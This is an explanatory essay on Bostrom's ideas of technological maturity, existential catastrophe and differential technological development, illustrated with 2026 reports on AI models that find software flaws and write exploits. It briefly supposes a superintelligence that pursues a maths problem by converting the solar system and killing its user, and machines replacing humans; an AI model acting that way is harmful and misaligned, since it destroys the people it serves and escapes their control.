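# Technological maturity and differential technological development as frameworks for AI risk

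## The question and the background it needs

Technological maturity and differential technological development are two ideas about how a civilisation should handle powerful technology. Technological maturity is the state of having nearly all the productive power and control over nature that physics allows. Differential technological development is a policy of speeding up the development of protective technologies and slowing that of dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024, gave both ideas their usual form. Both rest on the claim that how people govern and use a powerful technology matters more than how much of it they have or how soon they get it, which sounds like common sense but is hard to prove.

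Software security offers a small and fairly well-measured case. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in programs. As Mosk (2026) describes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a user points the model at a program and makes a brief request. The model reads the source code, guesses where the flaws are, checks each guess, and writes a report that includes a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to gain access. The program's owner can use the report to write a patch, but an intruder could also use it to break in.

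Anthropic restricted the firms to defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing, and its terms excluded companies under Chinese or Russian control. Mosk compared public records of disclosed flaws and found that, relative to Chinese technology firms, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm per month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from its earlier rate of 1.4%. This drop slightly overstates the programme's benefit, because the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Mosk calls the decline suggestive. The data also cover only the fixes that vendors issued, not whether users installed them.

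Attackers had no access to Mythos Preview, but they had other tools. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers used software written for red teaming, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find the weak points. They ran it on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and thought that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

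The power of the tools affected the results on both sides, so differences between the users may not be the whole explanation. The firms with the stronger model found more flaws than the firms with weaker ones, and the attackers' software did damage because it increased their power by making hacking faster and cheaper. It therefore remains an open question whether outcomes in general depend more on how much power exists or on who uses it, under what rules and with what judgment.

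### Four terms

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) added that the extinction must be premature and the lost potential must be for desirable development. Both definitions depend mainly on permanence. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

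The two halves of the definition require different kinds of evidence. Extinction is a matter of fact, but judging whether humanity has lost its potential requires a view about which futures would have been worth having, and people disagree about that.

To justify giving such risks their own category, Bostrom borrows an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a larger difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. Bostrom adds that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, some 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives in expectation.

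The calculation depends on treating the value of lives as additive and counting future people equally with present ones. Bostrom presents these as simplifying assumptions and gives other reasons for concern, such as loyalty to a project that earlier generations began. Readers who reject the calculation still have a practical reason for concern, because nobody can learn to manage an unrecoverable disaster by trial and error.

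Bostrom argues that most of this risk comes from human activity. Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred, but it has no such record with engineered pathogens or machine intelligence. In 2013 Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk for the century at 10–20%, and warned that such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgment.

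Superintelligence is the technology that matters most here. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field, including scientific creativity, "general wisdom" and social skills. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are not intellects. It also excludes a program that beats every human hacker but is mediocre at everything else. An essay on the website Edge argues that a superintelligence would be better at inventing than people are, so it would be the last invention they needed to make, and many technologies that are possible in theory could follow quickly.

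Bostrom did not assume that enough intelligence would also bring good judgment, though the phrase "general wisdom" might suggest it. Skill in reaching a goal does not ensure that the goal is a good one. In one of the disasters described in the 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device to do so, killing the person who asked.

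A dual-use technology serves both harmful and beneficial purposes, and some technologies make the two easier to separate than others. A reactor and a bomb share materials and know-how, but they are separate objects that inspectors can tell apart. With Mythos Preview, the defender and the intruder want the same report. Sometimes nobody intends the harmful use. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The work then appeared in the open literature. As the two uses become harder to separate, rules about the object itself achieve less, and more depends on rules about who may have it and for what purpose.

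Such rules are part of governance. Governance here broadly includes laws, norms and institutions, as well as a society's ability to coordinate, meaning that its members can act together even when each could gain by acting alone. It need not involve a government. Anthropic's terms of service, not a statute, kept Huawei and Kaspersky from accessing Mythos Preview. The definition includes coordination because good rules can fail without it. Bostrom asks whether anyone is safer if most countries outlaw a dangerous technology but a less scrupulous country continues developing it. Lower existential risk is also a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who contributed nothing, so markets will tend to supply too little of it.

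Rules can settle who may act, but they don't ensure good judgment. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blamed the growing danger from AI-assisted attacks on flaws that organisations had tolerated "for far too long". Those organisations had the means to fix the flaws, and in many cases nobody had forbidden them to do so.

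### AI in December 2026

When the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week. The half-hour figure is already out of date. By April, as Mosk describes, Mythos Preview was doing at scale the kind of search for software flaws that had taken skilled researchers weeks. It solved 73% of the expert-level hacking exercises set by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models; a year earlier no model could solve them. It also completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in three attempts out of ten, though the network had no active defenders. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking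 Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range (a practice network for attacks) that the institute has built. Google released its Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders first, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*. Useful capability is spreading well beyond such restricted releases. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours; more than 40,000 sites use the plugin. The NCSC (2026) writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress at the frontier "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

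The question is pressing because the strongest AI systems are improving within months, which leaves little time to write rules for them, while cheaper systems are reaching people whom no company has vetted.

### How the ideas developed

Bostrom worked out most of the framework in five texts, well before any of these systems existed.

- In 2002, *Existential Risks* set apart the disasters that would end or cripple humanity's whole future, and proposed differential technological development as one response.
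- In 2009, Bostrom's essay *The Future of Humanity* (2009) sorted the possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and posthumanity, a condition with capacities far beyond present human ones.
- In 2013, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defined technological maturity and classified existential risks by whether, and in what condition, humanity reaches it.
- In 2014, the book *Superintelligence* asked how machines might come to outthink people and how anyone could keep control of them.
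- In 2019, the paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argued that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people governed it far more tightly than they do today.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom measured success and failure against posthumanity, a notion that mixes what people can do with what they have become. By the 2013 paper, he had replaced it with a measure of capability alone. A civilisation could now reach the highest level of capability and still fail, if it used its powers poorly or had set itself up so badly that an early golden age could not last. This change matters for everything that follows because it separates power from its use and makes it possible to ask which counts for more.

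According to the 2013 paper, humanity needs a great deal of technology, insight and coordination, but the order in which it acquires them may affect its safety. For example, a technology that lets many people cause mass destruction could ruin a civilisation that has not yet learned to coordinate, but do far less harm to one that has.

### Three claims to test

The case for putting use ahead of amount rests on three claims, and each could turn out to be false.

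If physics limits what any technology can do, then technological capability has a ceiling, and a civilisation may reach it. What the civilisation does after that may matter for far longer than when it got there. This has little practical importance if progress stalls far below the ceiling, or if people can decide to stop and uphold that decision.

The value of technological maturity depends on how a civilisation reaches it. Two civilisations could end up with the same capabilities but very different futures, because one of them did something irreversible along the way. If most civilisations that survived to maturity ended up in roughly equally good condition, that would be evidence against this view, and survival and speed would be nearly all that mattered.

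People can steer the order in which inventions arrive, but this is difficult. Rival firms and states have reasons to hurry, one line of research contributes to others, and a tool that looks protective in the laboratory may serve attackers just as well outside it. Project Glasswing shows that a company can put defenders a few months ahead with a model it controls. It is much less certain that anyone can do the same for a whole field of technology, over decades and among rivals who do not trust each other.

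## What technological maturity means

Bostrom introduced technological maturity in 2013 as a measure of capability. A civilisation is technologically mature when it has capabilities that allow economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The definition does not include happiness, justice or good sense. Bostrom had already avoided calling the growth of technology "progress" in *The Future of Humanity*, because the word implies that things are getting better, and more capability need not make them better.

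The civilisation he has in mind is humanity, by which he means all intelligent life that began on Earth. He counts as intelligent anything that can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Intelligent machines that people had built could therefore bring humanity to technological maturity even after all the people had died.

### The parts of the definition

Economic productivity is how much a civilisation can make from what it has. Economists separate the method that turns inputs into outputs from the stock of inputs, and Bostrom uses the same distinction, with maturity referring to the method. A mature civilisation could therefore use matter and energy about as well as possible while having little of either. When newly mature, it would own a single planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. Because nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions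 of years to gather even 1% of the resources it could eventually reach.

Control over nature is the ability to bring about the physical states one wants, such as a cured disease or a diverted asteroid. Nature here includes human bodies and brains, but it is less clear whether it includes human societies. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to cover institutions and even rules for running a meeting, which would suggest that a mature civilisation also knows the best ways of organising itself. But a civilisation could know of a good institution and still fail to get rivals to join it, and his 2013 paper describes mature civilisations that split into warring factions.

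Bostrom's definition includes the words "close to" because the last small improvements might take forever, and a civilisation that lacked only those should still qualify. He gives no threshold, which doesn't matter while humanity is far below the maximum but makes some hypothetical cases hard to classify.

"Feasibly" is narrower than "possibly". For Bostrom, a technology is possible if physical laws and material constraints allow it. Some possible technologies might be so hard to develop that no amount of effort would produce them, and those don't raise the feasible maximum. He also measures the maximum over all the time available and assumes that no catastrophe interrupts the work, so being poor or unlucky does not lower a civilisation's maximum.

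To estimate the limits of technology, Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physics and computer simulation to work out how a system would behave before anyone can build it. The method does not always give a clear answer. For example, atomically precise manufacturing would assemble large objects from very small parts, each placed with atomic precision. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reports little consensus about whether this is feasible at all. If it isn't, the limit is lower than some people have supposed, but a civilisation could still be close to it. Mistakes about physics therefore affect the definition of technological maturity less than they affect any list of what a mature civilisation could do.

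### Capabilities that need only be available

A civilisation can be technologically mature without using its capabilities or having built the machines. Bostrom explains in a footnote that it only needs to be able to develop and deploy them easily and quickly once it decides to. He adds that a civilisation of superintelligent machines would therefore already be mature if it could rapidly invent the remaining technologies.

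In the paper, Bostrom expects that a mature civilisation could settle space on a large scale with von Neumann probes, which are automated spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find. It could redesign human biology through biotechnology or molecular nanotechnology. It could also build extremely powerful computers and use them to run emulations, which copy the structure of a particular brain, and wholly artificial minds that are sentient and superintelligent. He adds that there may be other technologies that nobody can yet imagine.

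Those examples mostly concern changes to the world around a civilisation, but Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, is more interested in how people could change themselves, and describes human nature at maturity as "entirely malleable". He calls this power "autopotency", which *New Book Summary*, a newsletter from the website ToSummarise, explains as the ability to modify oneself and one's own internal states. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) recounts some of the book's examples. Tiny robots could keep a body fit while its owner slept, and an AI could edit new knowledge and skills straight into the brain, so exercise and study would have no practical purpose.

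Physics would still set a few limits, and others would follow from what people want. *New Book Summary* gives the example of status, which stays scarce however much a civilisation can produce, since people cannot all rank above one another.

No one has built most of the things on either list, even as a prototype, so both lists are forecasts. Bostrom writes that a mature civilisation could "presumably" settle space. The definition does not depend on any single item, so if brain editing turned out to be impossible, a civilisation without it could still be mature.

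Superintelligence is especially important under the footnote's condition, because an intellect better than people at inventing could soon develop the remaining technologies. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) treats it as a transformative development because machines that replaced human researchers could build better versions of themselves and speed up work in other fields. Once the machines were good enough, the civilisation would meet the footnote's condition, even if it had not yet launched a probe or stopped anyone from ageing.

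The distance may be longer than this suggests, because thinking is only part of research. Experiments and building factories take time, and a treatment meant to add centuries to a life is hard to test in a short period. How much these delays matter depends on what "quickly" means, and Bostrom gives no figure. Elsewhere in the paper he calls a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the time a mature civilisation would have ahead of it. A century of laboratory work would be negligible on that scale, but the civilisation would still have to survive that long to reach maturity.

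### Four kinds of existential catastrophe

Bostrom's classification of existential risks by maturity has four classes.

| Class | Does humanity reach maturity? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Earth-originating intelligent life ends too early |
| Permanent stagnation | No | Humanity survives but stays below maturity for good |
| Flawed realization | Yes | Humanity arrives in a way that wastes most of the possible value and cannot be put right |
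| Subsequent ruination | Yes | Humanity arrives in good condition and later loses its prospects for good |

Extinction counts as premature if it comes before maturity. Bostrom would count a civilisation as a success if it reached its full capability, used it reasonably well and then died out as the universe ran down.

Permanent stagnation could happen in several ways. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, though Bostrom thinks anyone who predicts this should explain why nobody would rebuild. One possible reason is that the disaster destroyed a resource needed for rebuilding. Civilisation might also collapse and recover repeatedly. That would require an unusual cause, strong enough to bring down civilisation worldwide each time but never strong enough to cause human extinction, and the chance of staying in such a loop shrinks with every cycle. Or progress might level off, for example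 because a stable world government blocked further change. Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain could make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

Bostrom describes two forms of flawed realization: unconsummated realization, in which humanity never puts its mature technology to good use, and ephemeral realization, in which the good use cannot last. For example, humanity might miss its last chance to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can solve global coordination problems, and split into competing factions. The factions might then fight, or use up resources in a race to claim space.

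Bostrom includes subsequent ruination mainly for completeness. People alive now cannot do much about it except help humanity reach technological maturity in good condition. He also thinks it fairly unlikely, because a mature civilisation could spread over many worlds, would have few dangerous inventions left to discover, and would have superintelligent advice. The main remaining danger might be an intelligent enemy from outside.

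Bostrom calls the criteria for extinction and stagnation purely descriptive, whereas calling a future flawed or ruined requires a value judgment. Almost everyone would condemn a future in which a few people scraped a living from a wrecked ecosystem while great technologies lay unused, but other cases are much harder to judge. Bostrom mentions that if relieving the suffering of wild animals is an important value, a mature civilisation that never helped them might count as flawed, and many people have never considered whether they hold that value.

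The two descriptive classes still rest on a value judgment, because observation can show that a society has stagnated but not that stagnation is a catastrophe. Bostrom counts it as one because he regards losing the chance of maturity as an enormous loss on the face of it, given what a mature civilisation could do. His definitions do not imply that an existential catastrophe is bad all things considered, and one could even be welcome if it prevented a worse one.

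### Maturity and its neighbours

Writers on the future use several other terms for very advanced conditions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Technological maturity describes what a whole civilisation can do, so a civilisation might have AGI for a long time and still be far from mature. Superintelligence is more closely related to maturity because it might lead to maturity soon afterwards. But a civilisation that confined a superintelligence so tightly that people could not safely use its inventions would not be mature, because it would not have those inventions easily and quickly available.

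Posthumanity depends partly on what people have become. A technologically mature civilisation could leave human bodies and minds exactly as they are, as long as it had the means to change them. Conversely, people with greatly extended lives and improved memories might be posthuman in a civilisation that had yet to invent most of the technologies it could.

The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilisations by how much energy they use, from the energy of a planet to that of a star and then a galaxy. A newly mature civilisation on one planet would therefore rank low, and it might choose to stay low for a very long time. Bostrom points out that some computations need less energy when the universe is colder, so the best plan could be to save fuel and wait. A less advanced civilisation that captured all the light of its star and wasted most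 of it would rank higher.

People most often confuse technological maturity with utopia, and *Deep Utopia* may have encouraged this by discussing the two together. But Bostrom also makes assumptions beyond maturity itself: that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. The economist Robin Hanson, in the post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on his blog Overcoming Bias, finds it quite unlikely that creatures like present humans would stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world.

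Even if all the assumptions held, a good life would not follow automatically. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, contrasts older "shallow" utopias, which still have scarcity and illness but handle them fairly, with Bostrom's "deep" utopia, where people can have practically anything they ask for. Bostrom's book is largely about what would be left for them to do. Alexander is not sure the suggested answers work. Sport, for instance, might stop being interesting once a computer could predict from an athlete's genes and training exactly how much they would lift.

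### Three hard cases

A civilisation that could send probes to other stars but decides not to is still mature, because the footnote requires only the capability. Whether its future is flawed depends on why it holds back and whether it could reverse the decision. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* gives one sensible reason to wait. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent guardian to keep order wherever it lands, and suggests that it may be best to delay expansion until humanity is near maturity, when people would know better which dangers the guardians have to face. Such a delay loses little on Bostrom's timescale. But if a civilisation irreversibly decided never to expand, someone who thinks that a larger population of happy people makes the future better would call it a terrible waste, while someone who values a modest life on Earth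 might see nothing wrong with it.

A regime could permanently ban research when its technology is just short of the maximum. It would count as mature if it is already "close to" the maximum, and otherwise the ban could count as permanent stagnation. Even at some distance from the maximum, the regime may be mature if it has superintelligent machines that could finish the work quickly whenever the rulers allowed it. The classification matters because Bostrom treats permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe regardless of how people live under it. If the regime is mature, the ban is a catastrophe only if its results are bad, and under a kind government they might not be. Whether the ban is a catastrophe by definition can therefore depend on how one reads two vague expressions, "close to" and "quickly". The simplest remedy is to ask how people live under the regime in either case.

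In the third case, which Bostrom describes himself, machines replace people and build a rich, inventive economy, but none of them is conscious. By his definitions, this isn't human extinction, even if every human is dead, because the machines count as intelligent life that came from Earth. They have reached technological maturity, but he classes the outcome as a flawed realization, on the view that beings without experience probably don't matter morally.

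That verdict rests on the moral premise that a future without conscious beings is worth little or nothing, which most people would accept, though Bostrom treats it as arguable. The verdict also depends on whether the machines are conscious, which could be much harder to establish than whether they are productive. A machine could run a factory and discuss its feelings without anyone being sure that it had any. The definition of maturity avoids this difficulty because it covers only what the machines can do, but any judgment about whether the future went well must still address it.

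### Objections

The writer Calum Chace, reviewing *Deep Utopia*, finds the idea of a solved world implausible. He says that every challenge solved in the past revealed several new ones, and he expects this to continue. He prefers the technology writer Kevin Kelly's idea of a "protopia", which is already very good and gets a little better every day. If Chace is right, there may be no maximum for a civilisation to approach.

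People might keep finding new problems forever, in mathematics for example, without becoming able to do anything new with matter. Physics also sets firm limits. The speed of light restricts how fast a civilisation can expand, the supply of usable energy restricts what it can make, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature. These limits are good reasons to expect a ceiling on expansion and computing, but weaker reasons to expect one on the quality of designs, since no known law limits how good a medicine or a computer program can get. If improvements in design never ran out but became steadily less important, a civilisation could still count as mature, because the definition only requires it to be "close to" the maximum. If each improvement were as important as the last, the notion of maturity would fail, at least for that part of technology.

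Another, less serious objection is that activities compete for resources. A civilisation that uses its energy for computing cannot use the same energy for travel, so no activity or mix of activities is obviously the most productive. This is less of a problem because the definition concerns what a civilisation could do. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production-possibility frontier, the set of the best combinations that an economy can achieve. Better technology could hardly move a mature civilisation's frontier, and the civilisation could choose any point on it.

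Productivity and control over nature might also develop unevenly. A civilisation could run its factories very cheaply and have no cure for ageing, or it could be able to rearrange single atoms but find it too expensive to bother. Bostrom requires both without saying how to weigh a shortfall in one against a surplus in the other. This problem should shrink as a civilisation approaches technological maturity. With mature technology, he argues, most inputs to production become interchangeable and reduce in the end to basic physical resources. A civilisation that can turn raw matter and energy into almost anything is highly productive because it has such fine control. His definition in *Deep Utopia* fits this reasoning, since it drops productivity and mentions only control over nature. At humanity's current level, the two can differ a good deal, and "more mature" has no exact meaning when one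 civilisation leads in productivity and another in control.

The most serious objection is to how Bostrom uses the concept. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that defining catastrophe by the loss of technological potential builds one group's values into what looks like a neutral study of risk. They call the outlook behind this definition the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that exploring ways of being beyond the present human one has value. Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximize total well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

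Cremer and Kemp's best example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme counts this as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which many people would find bizarre. Cremer and Kemp also offer some evidence that the underlying views are rare. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are only some of these. The World Transhumanist Association's 2007 member survey received 760 responses, 90% of them from men. Cremer and Kemp accept that a rare view can be correct, but they argue that a small group should not use a definition to decide which risks everyone else ought to run.

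They overstate the case when they say that the scheme treats anything short of "the full exploitation of available matter" as failure, and a failure to spread beyond Earth as an existential risk. This misreads maturity itself, because under the footnote about availability, a civilisation that could settle the galaxy but stays on Earth has still reached maturity. Calling its future flawed would require a further judgment about value.

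The footnote also suggests a reply to the example of the sustainable world. Bostrom argues that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they should keep their options open and improve their ability to choose. A mature civilisation could have a simple, equal life on Earth if it wanted one, while a society stuck permanently below maturity could not have anything else, even if its members came to want it. On this argument, even someone who is neither a transhumanist nor a utilitarian can value maturity, because they might be wrong about the good life.

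This would be a good reason to want maturity if reaching it were safe, but the society in the example would have to develop dangerous technologies to get there. Its members could reasonably decide that a wider choice for their descendants is not worth the danger. Cremer and Kemp add that nobody can keep every option open. People have to close off some futures, such as dystopias, and they already rely on their values to decide which ones. Other moral traditions also support concern for humanity's future, but this adds little to the case for maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that those traditions give reasons to prevent extinction, and that the claim that humanity must reach the technological ceiling goes further.

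The objection challenges the practice of treating every permanent failure to reach maturity as a catastrophe, but not the concept of maturity itself, since one can define maturity without wanting to reach it. Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study the causes and likelihood of extinction and global disaster separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Bostrom's scheme partly allows this because it lists extinction as a separate class, but a single figure for existential risk combines extinction with other outcomes. Cremer and Kemp report that journalists have repeatedly mistaken the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe for the chance of human extinction. If researchers gave separate figures for extinction and stagnation, a reader who would be content for humanity to live quietly on Earth for a billion years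 could use only the extinction estimate.

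## Whether every feasible technology will eventually be built

A ceiling on technology matters in practice only if a civilisation is likely to get near it. Bostrom expects this because of the technological completion conjecture, which appears in *The Future of Humanity*. According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless they effectively stop developing science and technology.

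Extinction or a permanent ban on research would leave the conjecture's condition unmet, so someone can accept the conjecture and still expect humanity to stop far short of technological maturity.

The conjecture is also not true by definition. Bostrom gives two ways it could be false even if research never stopped. Some capability might be consistent with the laws of physics but so hard to develop that even endless effort would not produce it. Or people might be able to develop some capability but never do so, which would show that a feasible but dangerous technology can stay unbuilt forever.

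Bostrom doubts that gaps left by neglected research last. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where the sand is poured affects where piles rise first, but the box eventually fills. Neglected research gets easier over time because general knowledge and instruments improve while people work on other things. Eventually a tiny effort is enough, or another technology provides the same capability indirectly.

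AI itself may be an example of a feasible technology that was delayed. The researcher Matthijs Maas suggests in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that early funding for symbolic AI, which gives a machine explicit rules, may have held back neural networks by decades. Meanwhile, chip makers developed fast graphics processors for video games. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two of these processors to train a neural network that easily won the leading image recognition contest.

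There is also evidence that research is getting harder. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites economists who estimate that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. To keep progress at its present pace, research effort would then have to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year. If effort stayed constant and the decline never ended, all future research would yield only about 19 years of progress at today's pace. Extending the trend forever would be rash, and machines that do research could supply the extra effort. Still, the conjecture assumes only that research does not stop, and it may also need research effort to keep growing.

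### How the conjecture differs from determinism

Strong technological determinism makes the bolder claim that technology follows its own course and society can do little to change it. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written*, an essay from a company that wants to automate work, argues that people discover the "tech tree" rather than design it. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, which limits what people can develop and when. The essay's evidence is that isolated societies arrive at the same basic technologies, and that separate inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. For example, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886.

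This evidence shows only that an invention often comes quickly once its ingredients exist and many people want it, which is weaker than the conclusion Mechanize draws. Otherwise, the wait can be very long. The flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. Maas also mentions that mechanised sawmills came to England centuries late because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In a Cosmos Institute reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago calls the belief in inevitability closer to faith than to law, and uses renewable energy as a model for steering technology.

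Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with these delays. He does not predict when people will obtain a capability or who will obtain it first, and he adds that people may obtain one and never use it. He even allows that if history ran again, invention might continue only slowly, without an Industrial Revolution.

Fisher and Severini draw a similar distinction between Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom. Kurzweil, an inventor, calls the fusion of human and machine intelligence humanity's "destiny". Bostrom considers a posthuman future likely, but says this depends on whether present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Fisher and Severini suspect that the stronger belief influenced Bostrom's 2014 book anyway, because its forecasts relied on surveys of AI experts, many of whom may have shared that belief. This is a reasonable criticism of the book's forecast dates, but it does not affect the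 conjecture.

The lack of dates also makes the conjecture very hard to test, since somebody may later build any technology that is still unbuilt. *No True Scotland*, an essay from Maas's newsletter, warns against shielding a theory from evidence in another way, by dismissing any society that took an unusual path as not properly technological. One of its examples is Cahokia, which became a complex and dominant society in North America without a writing system. Cahokia is evidence against the idea that all societies follow one path, but not against Bostrom's conjecture, because other people did invent writing.

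### "Someone will build it anyway"

People often argue against trying to stop a technology on the grounds that it will arrive anyway. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's discussion of this argument in *Superintelligence*. He imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a risky field, and scientists who protest that the cut will achieve nothing because somebody will develop the technology if it is feasible. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found the same reasoning in six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where speakers argued that a pause was not feasible because AI was inevitable. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry.

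Bostrom remarks that when a government proposes to increase research funding, scientists almost never object that others would develop the technology anyway. The argument should apply to increases as well as cuts, because the extra money is wasted if others will do the work. One explanation is that researchers favour whatever brings them more funding. Bostrom also suggests that a technology may bring a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the world. If others will develop it anyway, the country can't prevent the harm and may as well take the benefit.

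Suppose there are ten equal countries, and a technology gives its developer a benefit of 2 but causes a harm of 10, split equally among all ten. The developer gains 2 − 1 = 1, the other nine lose 1 each, and the world as a whole loses 10 − 2 = 8. The developer gains even if nobody else would ever have built the technology, so a selfish government has a reason to go ahead without the futility argument.

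Believing the argument strengthens the temptation to build the technology. If another country is certain to build it, a country that holds back loses 1 anyway. Building it first would gain the country 1, leaving it 2 better off than if it held back.

The belief that a technology will be built anyway matters most to people who care about the whole world. If nobody else would build it, they should refuse, because the world loses 8 if it is built. If somebody else certainly would, the world loses 8 either way, and they might as well take the benefit for their own country. This reasoning requires certainty, so if there is only a 90% chance that someone else will build it, refusing still reduces the world's expected loss by 0.8.

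The result is worse if every country that develops the technology adds another 10 of harm. Each country still does better by developing it, whatever the others do, but if all ten develop it, each ends up with 2 − 10 = −8.

Each country is tempted to develop the technology because it compares the benefit with only its own share of the harm. A penalty of more than 2 units for developing it would remove the temptation, even for a country that expected others to go ahead. Three countries deciding together would bear 3 units of harm for 2 units of benefit, so they would refuse unless they thought an outsider would build it anyway. Agreements are harder to reach in practice because governments rarely know the size of the harm in advance, and those that expect to benefit may play it down.

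Believing the futility argument can also help make it true. Fisher and Severini point out that when people believe a transformative technology is coming, they feel pressure to develop it first. Their rivals then have more reason to hurry too.

### Cases of restraint

Maas lists many technologies that people delayed or abandoned, but several are weak tests of the conjecture because it concerns capabilities, not particular devices. France gave up hovertrains but built high-speed trains that run on ordinary rails. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, but all three had nuclear weapons. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. These decisions affected which countries have the bomb, but people still know how to make one.

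The growth of nuclear power in the United States slowed despite the technology's large commercial potential. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 hardened public opposition. New orders came only about thirty years later, and the first of those reactors entered service in Georgia in 2023. France went on building reactors of a similar type and for decades got most of its electricity from them. The contrast suggests that policy and public attitudes mattered, though American utilities also faced rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand.

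*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) uses nuclear power to question Bostrom's (2002) claim that preventing the development of a feasible technology is probably impossible if it has large commercial potential. Nielsen thinks it plausible that opposition stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. Someone might reply that these technologies therefore had no large commercial potential. Nielsen answers that public sentiment, among other things, can radically change a technology's commercial potential.

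Opposition did not prevent the development of nuclear power, since several countries were already generating nuclear electricity in the 1950s. The kinds of reactor that remain undeveloped have probably only been delayed, because the knowledge behind them survives and a government that wanted them could pay for the work.

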